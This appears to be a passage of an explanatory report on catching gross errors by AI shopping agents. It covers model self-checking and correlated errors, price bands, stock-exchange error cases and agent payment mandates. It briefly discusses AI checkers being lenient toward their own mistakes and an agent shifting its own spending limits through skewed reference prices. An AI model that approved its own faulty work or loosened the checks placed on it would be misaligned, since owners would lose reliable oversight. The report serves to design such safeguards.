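GPT-5.5, the model behind the Stockholm café by June, caught 50 per cent of its own wrong solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 58 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, caught 70 per cent. The small model's mistakes were probably easier to find, since it got only 12 per cent of its first solutions right, compared with 49 per cent for the two large ones. Its higher rate therefore doesn't mean that small models are better at checking. The large models also repaired more than 70 per cent of the mistakes they caught,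 while the small model repaired 24 per cent.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the value of a check as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

By that measure, the agents in Luo and colleagues' study gained about 20 percentage points from checking (52 minus 32), before any repairs. Lu and colleagues had 37 open models solve problems in areas such as mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge, then judge the answers. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family (a group of related models, such as Llama 3) checked them. The better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept its own wrong answers.

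Part of the reason may be that newer models already check as they go, which leaves fewer errors to find when they are asked to check again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of the answers from Qwen3 models, but in 1 to 2 per cent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Models also seem to be too lenient with their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each one accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after allowing for how lenient it was in general.

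It may help to run a check in a fresh conversation. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that models' false-alarm rate was up to 11.5 percentage points lower when the conversation showed that they had already repaired similar work. But the models weren't detectably better at telling good work from bad. They were just more willing to approve work, so a drop in false alarms alone doesn't show that checking has improved.

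### Why a second model misses the same errors

A second model is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that both miss an error:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if the misses are unrelated and rises the more the models tend to miss the same errors.

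Suppose a shop's agent misses 10 per cent of bad prices and a second model misses 5 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 bad prices.

| How the misses are related | Bad prices that both models miss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 5 |
| Moderately correlated (ρ = 0.25) | 21 |
| The agent misses everything that the second model misses | 50 |

In the last row, the second model would do just as well without the agent's check. The middle row is closest to what Gorbett and colleagues found when pairs of open models judged whether the same statements were true. The errors in each pair's answers had an average correlation of about 0.25 after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes.

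They also tested whether pairing models from different families helps, using classifiers that read the models' internal states. With one kind of classifier, mixed pairs had a lower correlation (0.26, compared with 0.36), but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. These small differences suggest that an owner choosing a checker should put accuracy ahead of which company made it.

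This seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that a model from another family makes a better checker, but the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured the advantage of having a model judge another model's answer, which avoids the usual bias toward its own reasoning. That doesn't help if both models learned the same wrong price from similar text, because neither will flag it, whoever wrote the order.

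Asking for several estimates and averaging them has the same problem. Suppose a café needs 1,000 paper cups a week, and three models estimate 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000. Averaging evens out the differences between the estimates, but the result, 10,000, is still ten times too high.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this effect in the Fermi problems on which small open models so often repeated their mistakes. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation ρ across the questions, then N answers are worth only

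N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For answers from the same model the correlation was 0.906, so 30 of them were worth about 1.1. It was 0.591 for answers from different models, which makes 30 of those worth about 1.65. In practice, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the typical error by 1.7 per cent. If the answers had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

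Letting the models discuss the problem mostly made them agree. In teams of five, each model saw the others' answers and could revise its own twice. The spread of answers fell by 93 per cent, but the team's shared error on each question hardly changed. Models that revised their answers alone improved about as much as those that saw the others' answers. So if five agents discuss an order and agree on 10,000 cups, their agreement is little evidence that the quantity is right.

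Mixing different models helped somewhat more. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than teams that each used only one of them, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič also had models list the quantities to multiply and let software do the multiplication. This increased the share of answers that were off by a factor of more than 100 from 52 to 67 per cent, because the models chose the wrong quantities. Larger models that reason at length might benefit more from such methods.

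Panels of models that vote on a verdict have similar limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and people disagreed about many items, so some of the errors are debatable.

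That objection is weaker for questions with an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored 91 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared about 350 models and found that the more accurate ones were more likely to make the same mistakes.

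Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a statement and, separately, its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. For the models' written answers, this exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. A shop could ask a model, in separate conversations, whether $12 is below the normal price of a laptop and whether it is at or above that price. The method fails if the model is consistent but wrong, for example if it answers both questions as though laptops normally cost $12.

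### What a second review finds, and its false alarms

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gives the most direct evidence in favour of a second model. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 43 per cent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57 per cent.

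This doesn't prove that mixing models helped. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The records of Claude's reviews are also incomplete, and software decided which comments matched a planted error. Song again found that a second review works better in a new conversation. A second review in the same conversation had the worst overall score of the ten methods tested.

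About 70 per cent of the comments in both the Claude and the GPT-5.4 reviews didn't match a planted error. Some of these may have pointed to real flaws that nobody had planted. Still, an owner who found seven in ten warnings useless would soon stop reading them.

Checkers differ in which mistake they tend to make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports results for systems that grade answers during training. On one set of maths problems, a language model accepted 34 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16 per cent of the right ones. Another grader, tested on different material, accepted only 2 per cent of the wrong answers but rejected 39 per cent of the right ones. If that grader reviewed a shop's orders with the same error rates, it would stop nearly every bad order but also hold up about two in five good ones.

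A warning in the prompt can have a similar drawback. In Yang and Wang's mechanics test, the warning made several models reject many more flawed problems, but five models also rejected valid ones, up to three out of nine. A form that offered the word "flawed" worked about as well without the warning.

An owner can also ask a model to write a program that does the checking, but the program may reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 222 such programs under several conditions. In each condition, between 68 and 75 of them rejected every case, good or bad, and these programs accounted for more than 93 per cent of all false rejections. An owner can easily find this fault by running the program on a few orders known to be good.

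Gross errors should be easier for a model to catch than most of the errors in these tests. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) showed a model wrong answers that it hadn't written and gave it a chance to replace them. It replaced 75 per cent of the answers that were close to the truth, 93 per cent of the more obviously wrong ones, and 99 per cent of those unrelated to the question. A second model that misses a slightly inflated bread order might still stop a $1 Cybertruck. But the model in that experiment was asked to judge one answer at a time, and a checker that reads hundreds of orders a day, almost all of them fine, could do worse.

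## Limits enforced by software and people

A fixed rule in software works the same way on the ten-thousandth order as on the first, and customers can't use persuasion to get a discount past it. But software checks catch only the errors that somebody wrote a rule for. Besanson's gate missed every change of unit because it had no rule for units.

### Programs that carry units

Most software stores a price as a bare number and leaves the unit in a column heading or in a programmer's memory. A unit-aware program stores the number with its unit and a record of what kind of quantity it is. *Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception* (2023) describes a database that gives each unit a code for the kind of quantity it measures. In the code A0E0L0I0M1H0T-2D0, the 1 after M and the −2 after T stand for mass divided by time squared. The code has no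 place for money or packaging, so a shop would have to add both.

Suppose flour costs $0.80 per kilogram and delivery costs $50 per tonne. Adding the bare numbers gives 50.80. A unit-aware program first compares the kinds of quantity, and would reject an attempt to add a price to a weight. Here both figures are money divided by mass, so a program that compared only the kinds would accept 50.80. A unit-aware program also compares the scales. A strict one rejects the sum until somebody converts one of the figures, while a lenient one converts the delivery charge to $0.05 per kilogram, since a tonne is 1,000 kilograms, and returns $0.85 per kilogram.

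*BioDimBench* measures how many errors get past a checker that ignores units. It has 500 generated biomedical problems, on topics such as doses and dilutions, and 3,000 candidate solutions, some with planted errors. A checker that compared only the final number with the answer key caught 60 per cent of the invalid solutions. It accepted answers with a plausible number and the wrong unit, so it would accept 5 milligrams in place of 5 millilitres. A checker that compared both number and unit caught every invalid solution and rejected no valid ones.

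The perfect score is less impressive because the checker was given the correct answers. A shop's software doesn't have the right price in advance. At best, it has the correct unit for each field, so it can catch a bakery agent that needs 25 kg of flour but orders 25 sacks. Even that works only if the order form states that it counts sacks and the agent submits "25 kg" instead of just 25.

The other four kinds of gross error pass a check of unit labels. The $12 laptop and the €1.25 refrigerator are priced in the right currency, and the 400 litres of milk is correctly labelled in litres. Mistral Small 4 reported 3,630 metres of board instead of 3,630 centimetres, which also passes because metres are a valid unit of length. To prevent that error, the program has to do the conversion itself instead of checking the label on the model's answer.

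### 610,000 shares at 1 yen

People have made gross errors on stock markets for decades. In December 2005, a client of the broker Mizuho Securities wanted to sell one share in J-Com, a Japanese recruitment company, for 610,000 yen. An employee swapped the numbers and offered 610,000 shares at 1 yen each, which was 41 times as many J-Com shares as existed, according to CBS News.

The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005) reports that the employee ignored a warning that flashed on his screen. He noticed the mistake 85 seconds after placing the order and tried three times to cancel it, but failed. The newspaper put Mizuho's potential loss at up to 30 billion yen.

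The Tokyo Stock Exchange normally limits how far a share price can move in a day, but on J-Com's first day of trading, the limit depended on the first price. According to the exchange's later explanation, Mizuho's order completed the first trade at 672,000 yen, which buyers were already offering. That set the day's lower limit at 572,000 yen, and the system silently changed the absurd price on Mizuho's unsold shares to that limit but kept the absurd quantity. A fault in how it handled these adjusted orders then blocked Mizuho's attempts to cancel.

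A price band, which rejects prices too far from a reference value, would have caught the order, because buyers were offering 672,000 times the stated price. A cap on the number of shares would also have caught it. A cap on the order's total value, calculated from the numbers the employee typed, wouldn't have helped, because one share at 610,000 yen and 610,000 shares at 1 yen both come to 610,000 yen.

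The Tokyo Stock Exchange's system now rejects any order for more than 30 per cent of a company's listed shares, according to JPX's *Canceling Executed Transactions*. For orders between 5 and 30 per cent, the exchange checks the details with the broker.

Brokers have had to set their own limits on each order since 2006. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Order Management Guidelines* (2018) required further limits, because a faulty program can send many small orders that each pass the per-order limits but add up to far too much. Similarly, on a small scale, the Stockholm café's agent placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours.

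The United States adopted a general rule in November 2010, six months after a sudden market crash. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission gave erroneous orders as one of its main reasons. Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject orders outside "appropriate price or size parameters", whether in a single order or several over a short period. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and enforce a credit or capital limit on the total. The rule doesn't define "appropriate" in numbers, so each broker has to decide.

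After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled only trades priced at least 60 per cent away from a reference price. Percentage limits are awkward for catching large errors because they treat high and low prices differently. A price 60 per cent too low is wrong by a factor of 2.5, but one 60 per cent too high is wrong by a factor of only 1.6. A shop that allowed prices up to 400 per cent away from the reference would block anything more than five times the reference but nothing that was too low, such as a $12 laptop. A limit set as a ratio, such as a factor of five either way, treats high and low prices the same.

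### Spending limits for agents

Payment companies are now building similar limits for agents. Google announced one system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from misleading a language model. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

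The system relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. One of its examples is a user who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and won't be there when they go on sale:

1. The agent tells the user what it thinks they want and drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable items, quantities and sellers. The payment mandate can limit the amount, the payee and the date.
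2. The user approves both on a screen that no language model controls, and software signs them.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and signs the purchase with its own key.
4. The seller's software compares the basket with the checkout mandate. The company that supplies the payment details compares the payment with the payment mandate. If either check fails, the purchase doesn't go through.

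If the user is present, they can approve the finished basket instead.

These checks will stop an agent that tries to buy 20 tickets when the user signed a mandate for two, but they won't catch an error in the mandate itself. If the bakery's agent confuses sacks with kilograms while drafting, the mandate will list 25 sacks and the purchase will match it. Only the user could catch that error, on the approval screen.

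AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A longer example on the same page follows the definition and writes a $200 limit as 20000. A program that expected dollars would read that as $20,000 and enforce a limit a hundred times too high, without any error message. The opposite mistake is safer because somebody would notice it. If a developer copied the short example and the software read it as cents, the limit would be about $1 and almost every purchase would fail.

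Converting from cents can also cause errors with foreign currencies. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment* describes a competing system in which the agent gets a payment token for one purchase from one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry date. The maximum is given in the currency's smallest unit, so 100 means $1.00 in dollars but ¥100 in yen, which has no smaller unit. Software that divided every amount by 100 would turn a ¥10,000 limit into ¥100.

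An owner can also set a crude limit without new technology by giving the agent a separate account with a small balance. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, recommends this in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* He says banks treat an agent's wrong purchase as one the customer authorised, so the customer may have to pay for it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the card standards body EMVCo is working on a way for card companies to see what a customer had authorised an agent to do, which may soon help them in such disputes.

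A spending cap is better at preventing large losses than silly purchases. A limit of $1,000 per gift would have stopped the $450,000 token transfer, as long as the software measured gifts in dollars rather than tokens. The same limit would have allowed most of the café's odd purchases, which were cheap. The table shows how each kind of rule would handle the five fictional errors from the start of the report.

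| Error | Unit check | Price band | Ban on selling below cost | Cap on each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sacks of flour instead of 25 kg | Catches it if the form states its unit | Misses it | Doesn't apply | Catches it if flour has its own cap |
| Refrigerator at €1.25 | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it if the agent also recorded the cost as €1.25 | Misses it |
| Laptop at $12 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
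| Cans bought at $3 and sold at $2 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| 400 litres of milk for ten people | Misses it | Misses it | Doesn't apply | Catches it if milk has its own cap |

Each error has at least one rule that could catch it, but the milk needs its own cap, which somebody has to work out. The flour also needs one if the form doesn't state its unit. The café's 120 eggs would probably have passed every rule in the table, because the problem was that the café had no stove.

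### How wide to make a price band

A narrower band catches more errors but also rejects more valid orders. The size of this trade-off depends on how much correct prices vary. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a price divided by its reference value, so x is 0 for a price equal to the reference and 1 for a price ten times as high. Suppose x for correct prices follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. About two-thirds of correct prices are then within a factor of 1.6 of the reference.

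Suppose also that one order in a thousand has a price ten times what it should be. Multiplying a price by ten adds 1 to x, so the wrong prices follow the same curve but centred on 1. Out of a million orders, 999,000 are correct and 1,000 are wrong.

A band of a factor of five flags an order when x is above 0.699 or below −0.699, because log₁₀ 5 is 0.699.

- False alarms: 0.699 is 3.49 standard deviations from 0. About 0.047 per cent of a normal distribution lies further out than that, counting both sides, which is about 470 of the 999,000 sound orders.
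- Errors caught: 0.699 is 0.301 below the centre of the errors, or 1.5 standard deviations. About 93.4 per cent of the errors lie above that point, so the band catches 934 of the 1,000.

For a factor of three, the edge of the band is at 0.477. This is 2.39 standard deviations from 0, so 1.7 per cent of sound orders, or about 17,000, fall outside the band. The edge is also 2.61 standard deviations below the centre of the errors, so the band catches about 996 of them.

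| Width of the band | Errors caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of ten | 500 | Fewer than 1 | Almost all |
| Factor of five | 934 | 470 | 66% |
| Factor of three | 996 | 17,000 | 6% |

A band that allows prices within a factor of ten of the reference misses half of tenfold errors. If the correct price is slightly below the reference, ten times that price is still inside the band.

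Narrowing the band from five to three catches about 62 more errors and adds about 16,500 false alarms, or roughly 270 for each extra error. If checking each alarm takes a dollar of someone's time, the narrower band is worthwhile only if a typical error costs more than about $270.

The owner can set two limits instead of one. Software could reject any price more than a factor of ten from the reference and send those between five and ten times away to a person. The outer limit would stop 500 errors and almost no sound orders. The person would get about 900 orders, of which 434 would be wrong, so each would be worth reading carefully. Tokyo's 5 and 30 per cent thresholds work the same way.

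Improving the reference value can help more than adjusting the width of the limit. If an owner buys from a few regular suppliers and the standard deviation falls to 0.1, a limit of a factor of three catches practically every tenfold error and raises about two false alarms per million orders. With a rough reference and a standard deviation of 0.4, a factor of five catches 774 in 1,000 tenfold errors and raises about 80,000 false alarms per million orders.

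Real prices probably don't follow a bell curve this neatly. Clearance sales and multipacks produce more extreme prices, so the true number of false alarms is likely to be higher. Smaller errors are also much harder to catch. If an agent confuses pounds with kilograms and the price comes out 2.2 times too high, a factor-of-five band misses it about 96 per cent of the time.

### Whether people read the warnings

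A person could in principle catch all five kinds of error, including the eggs. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that shoppers still want to make the final click before an agent buys something. But nearly every request they review will be sound. In the example above, someone who reviewed all million orders would see 999 good ones for every bad one, and at 30 seconds each, the job would take more than 8,000 hours.

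The Mizuho employee dismissed a warning on his screen. A spokesman told the Yomiuri that the warning "shows up from time to time", so the employee must have ignored it carelessly.

A trader at the bank Citigroup made a larger mistake in London on 2 May 2022. He meant to sell $58 million worth of shares but created an order for $444 billion, more than 7,000 times as much. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, Citigroup's software produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which nobody could override. The rest were soft blocks, which the software let the trader dismiss all at once, and he did so without reading them.

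The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked OK on a final confirmation showing a remaining total of about $196 billion, according to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. Further controls stopped a little more, and $189 billion went to a program that sells shares in small portions through the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the program had sold about $1.4 billion worth, according to Banking Dive, or 24 times what he had meant to sell.

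The bank had no hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, which would have stopped the whole order. Its blocks on individual shares stopped only part of it, and the remainder was still more than 3,000 times too large. The people who were supposed to monitor trading didn't catch it in time. Fortune (2024) reports that many of the bank's staff were away for a public holiday.

These two cases show how people can miss even enormous errors, but not how often, because newspapers and regulators rarely write about warnings that worked. The test in which people caught 64 per cent of wrong numbers isn't much help either, because the participants knew they were looking for errors. A shop owner could measure how well approval works by adding a few absurd orders to the queue and counting how many the approver stopped.

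The number of alarms affects whether anyone reads them. A factor-of-three band would give an approver 17 false alarms for each real error, while a factor-of-five band would give one false alarm for every two real errors.

The design of the warning probably matters too. The Citigroup confirmation included the total, but a total is easy to skip when every confirmation has one. For the bakery's flour, "625 kg, 25 times your usual order" would be harder to overlook than "25". FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, recommends that staff record why they released an order after a soft block, and that a supervisor review the reasons. These steps take time, so they would work only with a band that raises few false alarms.

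### New goods and old reference values

J-Com had no past share price on the morning of Mizuho's error, just as a shop has no sales history for a product it has never stocked. But buyers were already offering 672,000 yen, and the number of shares was public. Tokyo's 30 per cent rule works even on a company's first day of trading because it depends on the number of shares, not the price.

Since June 2023, the Tokyo Stock Exchange has also banned orders without a specified price on a new company's first day of trading, according to its *Prohibition of Market Orders for newly listed issues*. The ban wouldn't have stopped Mizuho's order, which had a specified price.

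FINRA advises brokers to choose reference data so that if one figure is missing, they can use another, such as the last sale or the previous day's closing price. An agent running a shop can do the same. It can use the supplier's invoice to set a minimum price for its first tungsten cube, and the size of the refrigerator to set a maximum quantity for its first order of milk. When there is nothing to compare with, the safest choice is a small first order that a person approves.

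Someone also has to keep the reference values up to date. The American rule requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year and their chief executives to certify them. A yearly review would be enough for most goods in a café, but not for tungsten. The European price of the refined tungsten salt APT more than tripled between December 2025 and August 2026. A check set in December to accept prices within a factor of three would have rejected every honest quotation by August.

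When a band starts to reject legitimate orders, the quickest fix is to widen it. FINRA's examiners have found brokers that raised limits during the day without recording why or making sure they later returned to normal. They also found limits that were unreasonable for the broker's business, order types that skipped the checks, and brokers that let an exchange or a software supplier set their limits for them. If professional brokers with a legal duty to maintain their limits make these mistakes, a café owner probably will too.

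The agent shouldn't maintain the bands itself. American brokers must keep their controls under their own "direct and exclusive control", which under Tokyo's guidelines means that customers can't change the settings. A shop should likewise keep the limits where the agent's tools can't access them. The agent can still affect the limits indirectly if software calculates the reference value from its past purchases. Suppose it has bought cans at $1 nine times and then pays $10 once. The average rises to $1.90, so a band of a factor of five around it would now accept $9. The median is still $1, so a band around the median would still reject $9.
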